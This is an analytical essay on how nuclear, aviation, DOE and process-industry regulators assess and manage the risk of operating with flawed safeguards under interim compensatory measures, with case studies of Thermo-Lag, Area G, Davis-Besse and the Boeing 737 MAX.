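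LIC-504 distinguishes the yearly rate of a temporary rise in risk while the flaw is present from the total probability the rise adds by the time of the repair. Staff use the yearly rate to decide whether to act at once. They may use the total for later decisions, such as how long to excuse a plant from a licence requirement.

A limit on accumulated risk alone would permit very dangerous operation for short periods. Although it sounds acceptable, a reactor that adds less than three in a million to the probability of core damage in a day has a core damage frequency of about one in 1,000 a year. Repairs often take longer than planned, so an operator who relies on a one-day estimate may still be running the plant a month later. The FAA similarly bans passenger flights when the risk is above one in 100,000 per flight hour, even if a quick repair is promised.

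### When the number rests on judgement

The most serious objection to these methods is that a newly discovered flaw has almost no failure record, so someone has to guess a failure probability. That guess may decide the result, and the calculation can make it look like a measurement.

Congress ordered a review of TARAM, the FAA's method for assessing risk in transport airplanes. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) made thirteen recommendations, according to the magazine *Flying*. It found that neither the TARAM handbook nor the FAA order then in force gave explicit guidance on how uncertainty in the results should affect decisions. The National Academies still supported having such a method and described TARAM as an "initial attempt" at one.

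The 2025 draft gives several ways to handle a lack of data. If a failure has never happened, analysts may divide 0.693 by the fleet's total flight hours, which gives the failure rate at which the fleet would have had an even chance of getting this far without a failure. For 5 million hours without a failure, the estimate is about one failure in 7 million hours. The 95 percent upper bound, three divided by the number of hours, is more than four times as high.

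Those hours are useful evidence only about the conditions in which the part ran, as with the pump motor's starts in a cool room. Five million hours of normal flight give very little evidence that an emergency slide will work, because the slide isn't deployed in normal flight.

Where data are missing, the FAA has analysts record how they reached each judgement and how confident they are in it. It also recommends a sensitivity study, repeating the calculation with high and low values, particularly when the uncertainty or possible harm is large or the result exceeds two-thirds of a guideline. It advises them to vary only one or two inputs and to avoid setting everything to its worst value at once. This makes sense if errors in the inputs are unrelated. But if engineers have misunderstood how a part fails, they could easily underestimate both how often it fails and how often the failure causes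 a crash.

The FAA also tells analysts not to inflate their estimates to allow for uncertainty, because exaggerated risks could draw limited staff away from worse problems. The NRC, by contrast, requires "demonstrably conservative calculations" of the increase in core damage frequency when its staff want to dismiss a problem as minor. An agency that ranks hundreds of problems needs comparable estimates, but before it drops one, it should know that even a pessimistic estimate of its risk would be small.

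Analysts can also test their assumptions by using them to calculate how many accidents the flaw should already have caused, then comparing the result with the record. For fatigue cracks, the FAA says that if no accident has happened, an analysis that predicts more than half an accident is probably too pessimistic, and one that predicts several is certainly too pessimistic.

A clean record doesn't justify this much confidence. If the true expected number of accidents is 0.5, there is still a 61 percent chance of seeing none, and if it is two, the chance is about 14 percent. Analysts who lower their estimates whenever the record is clean will sometimes dismiss a real danger. This is most likely with rare accidents, because a clean record is then the weakest evidence of safety.

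The draft has no fixed rule for the central problem, a result that is acceptable on the middle estimate but unacceptable on the high one. The review board decides after considering how confident the analysts are. LIC-504 has a similar gap, though it warns managers about common errors such as clinging to the first figure they hear or favouring the status quo. It also tells staff to use the uncertain assumptions to decide what to monitor afterwards.

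When nobody trusts the failure probability, engineers can still use the formula by working backwards from the limit. In the original example, with a demand every ten years, a 30-day repair and a limit of 0.0001, the plant stays under the limit if the pump's chance of failure is below about 1.3 percent. The engineers need only show that the chance is below that figure, without estimating it exactly. Even 120 successful starts in realistic conditions would not be enough, since they show only that the chance is below about 2.5 percent. If the engineers have no relevant evidence and must assume the pump will fail, the same limit allows them less than nine hours to repair it.

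## Substitute measures and deadlines for repair

Few repairs at a nuclear plant take less than nine hours. A plant that needs longer can lower the risk in the meantime by using a substitute for the safeguard. It may continue operating if the substitute covers the lost protection and the plant commits to a date for the permanent repair.

With a substitute measure in place, nobody has to decide whether the doubtful safeguard would have worked, or guess its chance of failure. But the substitute has to be good enough, and the repair has to happen on time.

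### Three uses of a compensatory measure

Under Chapter 0326, a plant may use a compensatory measure to maintain, enhance or monitor a component that is still operable, or to make an inoperable component operable again. For example, a plant might use one when a cooler that keeps an emergency pump's room from overheating has lost some of its capacity.

- If the pump is still operable but the room would come close to its temperature limit in an accident, staff could install a portable fan to win back some margin.
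- Staff could read the room temperature every two hours, so that they can act before the pump becomes inoperable.
- If the cooler fails completely and the pump becomes inoperable as a result, a fan with a reliable power supply might make it operable again.

Restoring a component this way has the largest consequences, because once the fan makes the pump operable, the licence's time limit for an inoperable pump no longer applies. The plant must still repair the cooler, but the deadline is much less strict. In Generic Letter 91-18, the NRC (1991) told inspectors that the timing of a repair should match its importance to safety. The NRC included a section on the timing of repairs in the 2015 edition of Chapter 0326 but removed it from the 2019 edition.

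The NRC wants these measures to be fairly simple, documented, and of little burden to operators. If a measure temporarily changes the plant or its procedures, the licensee must also review that change under 10 CFR 50.59, the federal rule that determines which changes need the NRC's approval first. This review covers the side effects of the substitute measure, not the original flaw.

The portable fan shows why this check is needed. Its cable might run through a fire door that staff have propped open, so that a fire next door could reach the pump. The fan might draw power from an emergency generator that has no spare capacity, or fall against the pump in an earthquake. If the substitute is a person, the plant also has to do the checks on manual actions described earlier.

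### The justification for continued operation

The term "justification for continued operation" grew out of the NRC's efforts in the 1980s to bring equipment up to new standards while reactors kept running. The 1983 federal qualification rule required companies about to receive an operating licence to show that the reactor could run safely while its equipment was not yet fully qualified. The NRC then used the term in letters to plants about earthquake resistance in 1987 and environmental qualification in 1988.

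The 1991 letter gave a general definition. A justification for continued operation is a plant's technical basis for asking permission to operate in a way that its licence would otherwise forbid. Writing one does not grant the permission. The NRC listed six things that a plant might consider in it:

- the redundant or backup equipment available
- compensatory measures, including limited administrative controls, which are rules that people have to follow
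- the safety function and the events it protects against
- conservatism and margins in the analysis
- the probability of needing the safety function
- the effect on the plant's core damage frequency

The last two items are relevant here because the plant is asking to run for a time without meeting its licence. They would be out of place in an operability determination, where the plant has to assume that the accident happens. For the untested pump motor, the plant could cite the second pump and the one in 10,000 chance that the pipe breaks in a given year.

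Some companies used the same name for other documents, such as the complete record of how they had handled a flaw, or the paperwork they wrote after finding the equipment operable. The NRC accepted this practice. A document with this title may therefore be either a request for permission or a record of a decision the plant has already made.

The NRC withdrew the letter in May 2016. Under the current chapter, a plant that expects to breach its licence should seek an amendment if there is time and may ask for enforcement discretion if there isn't.

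Department of Energy (DOE) sites still use justifications for continued operation. A contractor normally needs one, with a fixed end point, to keep operating under restrictions for more than about a month. Under DOE's guide, the document should describe the temporary controls, and its analysis may be simpler than a full safety analysis if its assumptions are more pessimistic.

An earlier version of the guide went further in limiting how long a justification could last, as Mitchell (2011) explained to contractors in *Best Practices in Support of Implementing the revised DOE USQ Guide*. A justification would usually end with an event, such as staff putting modified equipment into routine service. It was not supposed to outlast the facility's next annual safety update unless the contractor had submitted it within three months of that update. A contractor that could not meet this limit was supposed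 to tell DOE why. A justification could tighten the facility's operating limits but not loosen them, and contractors were not supposed to use one for planned work.

### Repair times at process plants and offshore

Chemical plants and refineries use automatic systems of sensors, controllers and valves to stop a process before it becomes dangerous. The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, was published in 2003, with a second edition in 2016. When staff find a dangerous fault in such a system, they must take compensating measures that keep the process safe or, if they can't, bring it to a safe state. To keep running with part of the system bypassed, the company must show through a hazard analysis that the measures reduce the risk enough.

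The standard also uses a maximum permitted repair time, the longest a company allows for a repair after detecting a fault. The company chooses this time and may make it shorter than its usual repair time to reduce the risk, or longer if the risk is low. Engineers can use the figure to calculate how often the system will be unavailable, so a repair that overruns makes the calculation wrong.

The risk during a repair depends on both the reliability of the substitute and the time allowed, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an automatic trip that fails once in every 200 demands breaks. Until it is repaired, an operator watches a separate pressure gauge and closes a valve by hand, and would fail one time in ten. The plant's risk from high pressure is now 20 times its normal level, so a 72-hour repair carries as much of that risk as 60 days of normal operation. With no substitute,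 the same repair would carry as much as 600 days.

Oil and gas companies in British waters make similar decisions through an operational risk assessment. Under the United Kingdom's safety case regulations, a company must identify its installation's safety-critical elements, which are the parts that could cause a major accident if they failed or that are meant to prevent or limit one. Each element has a performance standard, and an independent verifier checks that it is suitable and in good condition. When an element falls short, the company assesses whether to continue, restrict operations or shut down. The assessment normally lists the substitute measures, includes an expiry date and goes to a more senior manager if the risk is higher.

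With this method, each assessment may look reasonable on its own even when the substitute measures can't all be carried out together. Suppose a platform has a faulty gas detector, a slow fire pump and a shutdown valve that sticks. The three assessments may rely on the same technician to patrol the area, start the pump and close the valve, but one person can't do all of that in one emergency. The company therefore has to assess the combined effect of its impaired safeguards.

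Between 2004 and 2007, Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined the upkeep of nearly 100 offshore installations. It reported that companies poorly understood how worn ordinary equipment could affect safety-critical elements in a major accident. A substitute measure may depend on such equipment, for example a radio, a walkway or emergency lighting.

In the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people and led to the British safety case system, a substitute measure failed in the emergency. The platform's fire pumps could start automatically, but the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers from the water intakes. After the first explosion, nobody managed to reach the pumps and start them. Manual starting may be a good substitute on an ordinary day, but it depended on a route that the fire cut off.

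### Fire watches in place of Thermo-Lag

The most practical objection to this approach is that interim measures can last for years. This happened in the American nuclear industry with a fire-resistant material called Thermo-Lag.

Reactors have duplicate sets of cables for their safety equipment, and one fire can destroy both if they run close together. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables, the NRC required plants to protect at least one set. One way was to wrap the cables in a barrier that would withstand a fire for one or three hours, and many plants used a barrier material called Thermo-Lag.

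In June 1992 the NRC issued a bulletin to plants after Thermo-Lag failed fire tests on wide cable trays and small conduits. A supplement in August extended the concern to Thermo-Lag barriers more generally. The NRC asked plants to take compensatory measures, such as fire watches, until they either showed that the barriers worked or replaced them.

The repairs took much longer than a typical outage. Companies had to test the barriers, then strengthen them, replace them or reroute the cables. In 1998, six years after the fire watches began, the NRC was still issuing orders that committed individual plants to completion dates.

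In July 1997 the NRC issued an information notice about inadequate or inappropriate interim measures for fire protection. Lochbaum cites the notice as guidance on running a reactor with a known flaw. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that some reactors had relied on fire watches and similar measures for long periods instead of making repairs. The NRC had no central record of how often this happened.

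A fire watch is also a different kind of protection from a barrier. Suppose an unprotected cable fails 20 minutes after a fire starts, and a patrol needs 5 minutes to get the fire under control. If the patrol passes once an hour, it will arrive in time for only a quarter of fires. If the flawed barrier still holds for 40 minutes, the figure rises to 58 percent. With a sound one-hour barrier it would be 92 percent, and a three-hour barrier would hold long enough in every case. (These times are invented.)

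Some arguments favour the fire watch. A patrol can remove rubbish or stop unsafe welding, which a barrier can't do. Detectors and sprinklers may also cover the same room, so the patrol may not be the main protection. A continuous watch in the room does much better than an hourly patrol, but it needs staff day and night.

### Strainers that could clog

The problem of debris in reactor cooling systems took even longer to resolve. If a large pipe breaks in a pressurized water reactor, the most common American type, emergency pumps first draw water from a tank and then, when the tank runs low, from a sump at the bottom of the containment building, where the spilled water collects. Strainers keep debris out of the pumps. But the jet from the broken pipe can tear insulation off nearby equipment, and if enough of it clogs the strainers, the pumps may lose their water supply.

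In July 1992, steam from a valve at Sweden's Barsebäck plant stripped insulation from pipes, and the debris clogged strainers. In 1996 the NRC opened Generic Safety Issue 191 on the same problem in pressurized water reactors.

In June 2003 the NRC asked plants either to confirm that their sumps met the regulations or to describe their interim measures. These included training operators to recognise a clogged strainer, cleaning the containment building more thoroughly and arranging to refill the water tank. Plants could also change their procedures to delay the switch from the tank to the sump. For example, if two pumps would empty the tank in 90 minutes, stopping one early might make the water last up to three hours. This gives the debris more time to settle and the operators more time to find water, but the reactor will still need the sump later.

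The NRC set a deadline of 31 December 2007 for the permanent changes. Plants installed much larger strainers, but many needed more time, partly because chemicals in the water could make it harder for the water to get through the debris. Fine fibres could also pass through the strainers and collect in the core. The NRC closed the generic issue in July 2019, nearly 23 years after opening it, though reviews of individual plants continued.

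Those 23 years overstate how long plants relied on training and procedures alone. Plants had installed most of the new strainers by about 2008, which reduced the risk long before engineers settled the remaining questions. At plants with Thermo-Lag, by contrast, a fire watch might remain the main substitute until workers finished the last barrier.

### The 2007 review of DOE's justifications

Better figures on duration come from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a federal agency that gives DOE independent safety advice. DNFSB (2007) counted nearly 50 justifications for continued operation in effect at DOE's defense facilities on 10 January 2007. Their average age was 434 days, about 73 percent were more than a year old, and the oldest was more than four years old. The true number of justifications may have been higher, because many sites did not track them well.

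Many did not involve an unexpected flaw. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, 13 of 18 appeared to cover planned operations or maintenance, contrary to DOE guidance. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee had obtained one so it could complete overdue safety checks. DOE's national guidance was about four paragraphs long, and the Pantex weapons plant in Texas had added only two sentences of its own.

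DNFSB compared this with the NRC's use of enforcement discretion at reactors, where most of the 2006 approvals lasted one or two days. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DOE, because a reactor operator may need a day to finish repairing a pump, whereas a DOE contractor may have to rewrite a building's safety analysis. But the NRC also required a risk assessment, a proposed schedule and independent verification, and tracked each case until it closed.

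A count on a single day also overrepresents long cases. Suppose that each year DOE approved twelve justifications lasting one month and one lasting four years. On an average day, one short justification and four long ones would be in effect, so long cases would make up 80 percent of the count but only 8 percent of approvals. The survey therefore does not show that most justifications run for more than a year, but it does give a fair picture of how facilities spent their time under interim rules, which matters more for risk. The ages also understate the final durations, because none of these justifications had ended.

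DOE revised its guide after the review. The limit Mitchell described in 2011, which was tied to the annual safety update, was a response to concerns from DNFSB and congressional auditors about how long justifications lasted.

### Area G at Los Alamos

Area G, a radioactive waste site at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, is a more recent test of DOE's approach. It stores and repackages waste containing plutonium and similar materials. Its safety analysis was an interim document, a shorter type that DOE intends for facilities with less than five years of operation left.

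In January 2020 the contractor, N3B, found that a fire calculation relied on a doubtful assumption about the spacing between waste containers. More errors followed, and DOE ordered a wider review. DNFSB's *LANL Area G Safety Posture and Justifications for Continued Operation* (2022) records 24 declared inadequacies by March 2022. In response, DOE approved six justifications for continued operation, which added 49 safety controls, most of them administrative.

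DOE was slow to review some of the interim cases. In February 2020 N3B declared a problem with the sampling of flammable gas in waste drums, and it submitted its evaluation in March. DOE rejected the evaluation 167 days later. N3B sent a revised version in October, and DOE took another 125 days to approve it. The decision on the temporary controls was supposed to take weeks but took about a year. DOE's local office blamed limited staffing.

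Expiry dates did not always end the interim arrangements either. Two of the 24 inadequacies, both declared on 29 December 2020, were earlier interim approvals that had expired. N3B dealt with both in a new justification for continued operation. The dates were useful because they made N3B go back to DOE, but they were more like review dates than deadlines because they led to another temporary approval.

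The permanent solution was a new safety analysis, and it fell well behind the schedule of 2022.

| Step | Plan in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| N3B submits the new analysis | February 2023 | July 2024 |
| DOE reviews it | 120 days | 109 days, with approval in November 2024 |
| N3B puts it into effect | Later in 2023 | Still waiting for a revised version in July 2025 |

After approving the analysis, DOE told N3B to submit a more usable version by the end of March 2026 (the July 2025 status comes from DNFSB (2025)). N3B did so that month and, according to DNFSB (2026), resubmitted it for approval in June, more than six years after the first of the 24 declarations.

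Despite these delays, DNFSB's staff considered Area G's interim controls adequate in 2022 because N3B planned only limited work. They were more concerned about three possible accidents that could expose a person outside the site to a radiation dose of roughly 10 to 18 rem even with the controls in place. Under its guideline, DOE expects stronger controls for doses above 25 rem. One of the accidents was a fire at a machine that measures waste. N3B relied on a fire watch there, and the staff wrote that a fire suppression system would be more reliable.

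N3B's best answer was that it needed the full set of radioactive sources at that machine for only about five hours a year, less than 0.1% of the time, so even a fairly weak substitute measure might leave little risk. This argument holds only if staff keep the sources apart for the rest of the year, and keeping them apart is itself another administrative control.

The new analysis kept much of the interim approach. N3B had written it for the site as it stood, without major physical improvements, and argued that a facility with a limited life did not warrant new fire suppression systems. DNFSB's staff disagreed, because cleanup could continue for the foreseeable future. DOE said it had approved the controls because of the analysis's conservative assumptions, not because of cost or the site's expected life.

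Interim measures can thus become permanent even when the paperwork ends on schedule. In a similar case, Los Alamos introduced compensatory measures in March 2023 for moving radioactive materials around the site and later wrote them into its permanent safety documents, according to DNFSB's *Recommendation 2023-01* (2024). This can be sensible if the measures work well, and it at least puts them through a full review. But a plant should have to show that any substitute it adopts permanently is as good as the safeguard it replaced.

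### Evidence that a substitute is good enough

To show this, engineers can hold the substitute to the original safeguard's requirements for what it has to do, how quickly, for how long and in what conditions. For a fire watch, they would need to know how fast a fire could damage the cables and how long a patrol takes to find and control it. They would also need to check that smoke or a power cut wouldn't stop the patrol from reaching the fire.

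Records can then show whether people do the job. An hourly patrol makes 8,760 rounds a year, so missing one percent leaves about 88 gaps. Like the pump motor's starts in a cool room, though, completed rounds are weak evidence of performance in an emergency. Unannounced drills are better evidence, especially at night or when the crew is busy with other work.

Even drills can rarely show that a person is as reliable as a good automatic system. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a plant would need 300 drills without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the substitute fails less than once in 100 demands, and 3,000 to show that it fails less than once in 1,000. Equivalence is much easier to show if the substitute is equipment that already has its own accident tests, such as a qualified spare pump.

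A plant without such a spare can still justify a weaker substitute during a short repair. In the earlier example, the process had 20 times its normal risk with an operator at the pressure gauge, which may be tolerable for three days. Over six years, roughly as long as the Thermo-Lag and Area G measures lasted, the same arrangement would create as much risk as 120 years of normal operation.

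## Two interim decisions that went wrong: Davis-Besse and the Boeing 737 MAX

In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse reactor run for seven weeks past an inspection deadline. In 2018 the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a fatal crash while Boeing rewrote the plane's software. Both agencies had substitute measures, a date for the permanent solution and a calculation of the interim risk. Each calculation depended on an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

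### Cracked nozzles and a draft shutdown order

The head of a reactor vessel is its steel lid. Davis-Besse's was 18 feet across and more than 6 inches thick, and 69 vertical tubes called nozzles passed through it. High-pressure cooling water containing boric acid filled the nozzles.

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant revealed large cracks running around several nozzles. A crack along a nozzle's length mostly causes leaks, but one around its circumference can make the nozzle snap and shoot out of the reactor lid, letting cooling water escape through the hole. In August the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. A thorough inspection required a shutdown.

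Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the reactor shut down for refuelling on 31 March 2002 to inspect its nozzles. The reactor was probably already leaking, which its licence did not allow. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. FirstEnergy had not recently looked at all of Davis-Besse's nozzles, and one of the company's managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely.

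In mid-September, NRC staff concluded that the plant met only one of five safety principles, compliance with the existing inspection rules. They found its layers of protection, safety margins and monitoring inadequate, and the added risk of core damage too high. By 21 November the staff had drafted an order to shut the reactor down by the end of the year.

The NRC never issued the order. At the end of November it asked whether FirstEnergy could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day the company offered to shut down by 16 February and to lower the operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F (318°C to 314°C) to slow the cracking. It would also assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted within days.

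These substitute measures were weak. One NRC official called them "window dressing", because a slightly lower temperature would hardly affect a crack in seven weeks. The agency's staff thought a dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly, but after approving the delay they learned that FirstEnergy planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

### The risk estimate and the corrosion it left out

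NRC staff estimated a one in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a loss of cooling water. FirstEnergy supplied the estimate that about one in 370 such accidents would damage the core. Multiplying the two gives an added core damage frequency of about one in 18,500 per year. The NRC reported an added risk of about one in 200,000 for the seven weeks, but scaling the annual figure to seven weeks gives about one in 140,000.

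The yearly figure roughly doubled the plant's normal risk of core damage and was more than five times the level at which NRC guidance would normally rule out a permanent licence change. The seven-week figure was ten times the guideline of the time for relaxing technical specifications. NRC officials answered that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants. The NRC's later procedure, LIC-504, sets its guideline for immediate action at nearly 20 times the yearly figure, so the size of the risk estimate alone does not settle whether the decision was wrong.

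More seriously, the estimate covered only the risk of nozzles breaking off and left out the possibility that leaking water would corrode the lid.

Engineers had known for decades that boric acid can corrode carbon steel. But hot water escaping from a reactor usually flashes into steam and leaves dry crystals, which do little damage. In 1993 the industry and the NRC considered whether nozzle leaks could severely corrode a reactor's lid. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, they decided this was unlikely because plant staff would detect a leak before it did much harm.

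This assumption failed. FirstEnergy later estimated that the worst nozzle had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the unidentified leakage the licence allowed. The leak was too small to stand out, and some of the acid apparently stayed wet beneath the dry crust.

After the February shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid. In early March they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches through the full thickness of the carbon steel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* records that they found it by chance while repairing a nozzle. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the water. The lining was not designed to withstand the water's pressure, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking.

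The omission could have made the NRC's estimate much too low. If the lining had a one in ten chance of bursting during the seven weeks (an invented figure), and one such accident in 370 damaged the core, the added risk would be about one in 3,700. That is more than 50 times the NRC's estimate.

### What the NRC could have known in 2001

No one at the NRC knew about the cavity when the agency agreed to the delay. But GAO lists several pieces of evidence that the agency already had or could easily have found.

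- A 1987 industry study concluded that concentrated boric acid could corrode steel by up to 4 inches a year at the temperatures found on a vessel head. At that rate it would go through the Davis-Besse lid in less than two years.
- An internal NRC memo of 1994 accepted that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but put the time before this threatened the lid's strength at six to nine years or more.
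- During the plant's 2000 refuelling outage, the NRC's resident inspector saw evidence of rust and boric acid on the lid. Boric acid had also clogged air monitors.
- France already required plants to remove the insulation and inspect the nozzles at every refuelling, and French plants were replacing lids that showed signs of cracking.

The inspectors didn't recognise what the deposits might mean and didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have understood. Officials who oversaw the plant told GAO that the vessel head was "not on the radar screen".

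The NRC set up a task force to find out why it had missed the corrosion. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. It found that FirstEnergy had treated symptoms, such as acid deposits, without finding the leaks that caused them. The task force did not analyse the decision to delay the shutdown, partly because the NRC's inspector general was already investigating it.

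The inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had driven the decision "in large part". He also found that the NRC seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. GAO similarly criticised the NRC for believing it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for breach of the licence, when it could get that proof only by shutting down the reactor for an inspection.

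In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) rejected most of the inspector general's findings on behalf of a unanimous Commission. He wrote that the relevant experts had all agreed that running until 16 February posed no significant safety concern. The inspection then found cracks of the size and type they had predicted. He said that condemning the decision because of corrosion that staff did not know about was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". He denied that the NRC required absolute proof, and said the agency would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify the delay. He conceded that staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the substitute measures.

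The inspector general's office stood by its report, but a member of the office told the trade magazine ENR that it had not accused the staff of sacrificing public safety. A document published by the campaign group NIRS goes further, claiming that the NRC knowingly broke its own safety policies.

GAO did "not necessarily question the decision", given the limited information available and the absence of an accident, but it faulted how the NRC had reached it. The NRC had no guidance written for shutdown decisions, did not analyse the uncertainty in its estimate, and took a year to explain its reasoning. GAO's consultants thought a proper analysis would have shown so much uncertainty that the estimate had little value. NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft was not balanced and pointed out that the agency has to rely heavily on plants for complete and accurate information.

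Meserve's defence is strong, but it covers only the cracks. Staff were right about whether a nozzle would break off within seven weeks, but they also needed to ask what else a probable leak might be doing to the reactor. The experts' agreement was also narrower than it sounds. GAO found that no staff told managers that a nozzle was likely to break off, but some were concerned about continued operation.

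The delay was also a small part of the failure. The corrosion had probably developed over several years, so a shutdown in December would have ended the danger only seven weeks sooner. The NRC's pressure brought the shutdown forward six weeks from the date FirstEnergy wanted.

### A directive to pilots while Boeing changed the software

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS acted on a single sensor, which on this aircraft was wrong by 21 degrees. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up.

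Unlike the untested pump motor, MCAS itself created the danger when it malfunctioned. The safeguard was the crew, whom Boeing expected to recognise the fault and switch off the system that was moving the tail.

The FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines on 7 November, nine days after the crash. The agency warned that one bad sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands, and told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, a tail surface that moves without crew command. The directive was the compensatory measure until Boeing changed the software.

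The directive did not mention MCAS, which most pilots had never heard of, and it required no new training. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA had deleted the name from a draft. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later said that an unfamiliar name could have confused crews in an emergency, when they needed to recognise the runaway stabilizer rather than investigate MCAS. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people use complex systems, told the committee that the warnings in an MCAS failure differed significantly from those in an ordinary runaway, and that this would slow the pilots' diagnosis.

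Dickson's reasoning would make sense if the crew saw a familiar fault. But a bad sensor could also make the control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings. A pilot would have to identify the right problem among these before the standard procedure could help. Three days after the directive, Boeing described MCAS to airlines, many of which had asked for information, but the FAA still required no training on it.

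### The estimate of one pilot in 100

On 3 December the FAA completed a risk assessment using its TARAM method. Analysts assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to an MCAS fault. Even with the directive in force, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing never changed the software. FlightGlobal reports that they assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and the House committee gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 years. The FAA expected a software fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly until then.

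The risk the FAA was accepting for the next seven months was much smaller than the lifetime prediction. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet had grown to 387 by March 2019. At that size, the chance of another crash in seven months would be about 2.4 percent, and the expected number of deaths about 4.5.

This rough calculation probably understates the risk because the fleet would have taken years to reach 4,800. Even so, the result is above the limit of three expected deaths in the FAA's 2025 draft handbook, and well above the limit of one for preventing a second catastrophic accident. The FAA was working under an earlier policy in 2018, but an analyst applying the present guidelines to these figures would have had trouble justifying a seven-month correction period.

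The result also depends on the estimate that one pilot in 100 would fail. If one in four would fail instead, the risk would be 25 times higher, and the chance of another crash before July would be about 44 percent.

Boeing had evidence that the FAA's assumption was too optimistic. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance allows four seconds to recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but told the committee it could find no record of sharing the result with the FAA. One slow response doesn't establish a failure rate, but it was a strong reason to run more tests, especially since a test pilot should do better than most pilots.

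The FAA could also have checked its assumption against the crash that had already happened. Before the Lion Air accident, about 240 aircraft had been in service for at most 19 months, or less than 380 aircraft-years in total. On the FAA's estimate, the chance of a fatal MCAS crash in that time was no more than about one in 25. The comparison is imperfect because the estimate applied to pilots who had received the directive, and the Lion Air crew had not. But to reconcile the estimate with the crash, an analyst would have to believe either that the crash was very bad luck or that the directive had made pilots much better at handling the fault.

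### The second crash and the FAA's defence

On 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had again set off MCAS. The FAA grounded the aircraft that month. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAXs between the two crashes.

Boeing's estimate of the repair time was also optimistic. In November 2018 a Boeing official told the union for American Airlines pilots that the changes would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The aircraft was still out of service 22 months later, although by then Boeing was making much more extensive changes. Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for 'Horrific Culmination' of Failures* (2020) quotes Boeing as saying it had "learned many hard lessons" and reports that the revised design had undergone more than 375,000 hours of engineering and testing. In January 2020 Boeing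 recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, after years of trying to avoid it.

Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator after the crashes, told Congress in December 2019 that the agency had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air accident when it let the 737 MAX keep flying. His later written answers weaken this defence, because in them he confirmed that the FAA knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and that by the time of the directive it had decided a design change was necessary.

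Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, gave committee staff a better argument: pilots are part of an aircraft's safety system, and the FAA relies on them to handle certain failures. This is true of many faults, and grounding every aircraft whose safety depends on its crew would end commercial flying. But this doesn't show that 99 pilots in 100 would handle this particular fault. When asked, Bahrami said that what the FAA had learned about MCAS after the Lion Air crash did not raise serious red flags for him.

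The committee's Democratic majority produced the report, and some of its evidence emerged only after the second crash. In September 2019, for example, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots' response times. It would be unfair to judge the FAA's actions in December 2018 by that later finding.

The FAA already knew that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly. On 17 December, Boeing also told the agency that it had not fully analysed erroneous data from a single sensor and had not updated its hazard assessment after changing the design. Boeing said this broke no rules, and an FAA draft review reached the same conclusion in February, but that conclusion did not make the one in 100 estimate more reliable. Boeing's admissions, made three months before the second crash, were a reason to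 revisit the December decision.

### Two failures out of how many decisions?

These cases are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often interim decisions go wrong. A fair sample would also include little-known decisions. Under the same 2001 bulletin, for example, the NRC let the D.C. Cook plant postpone the inspection of its second reactor until mid-January 2002, partly because that reactor had been shut down for about a month the previous autumn.

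NRC officials told GAO that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. If one in 1,000 led to a serious accident, there would be one or two a year, so the true rate must be far lower. But most of those decisions probably did not involve a flawed safeguard. The total also does not show how many interim judgements were later reversed.

The number of accidents understates how often people wrongly trust a safeguard, because a safeguard that would have failed may not be needed before it is repaired. Davis-Besse had no accident, and if workers hadn't found the cavity while doing another job, the delay might have looked like a success.

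The strictest rule also looks best in hindsight. Restricting operation first would have revealed the Davis-Besse cavity seven weeks earlier and kept the Ethiopian Airlines flight on the ground. But looking only at disasters favours stopping, because it leaves out unnecessary shutdowns and their costs. The argument for grounding the MAX is still stronger than the argument for shutting down Davis-Besse, since a parked aircraft is already in a safe state and the FAA itself had estimated that the interim risk was high.

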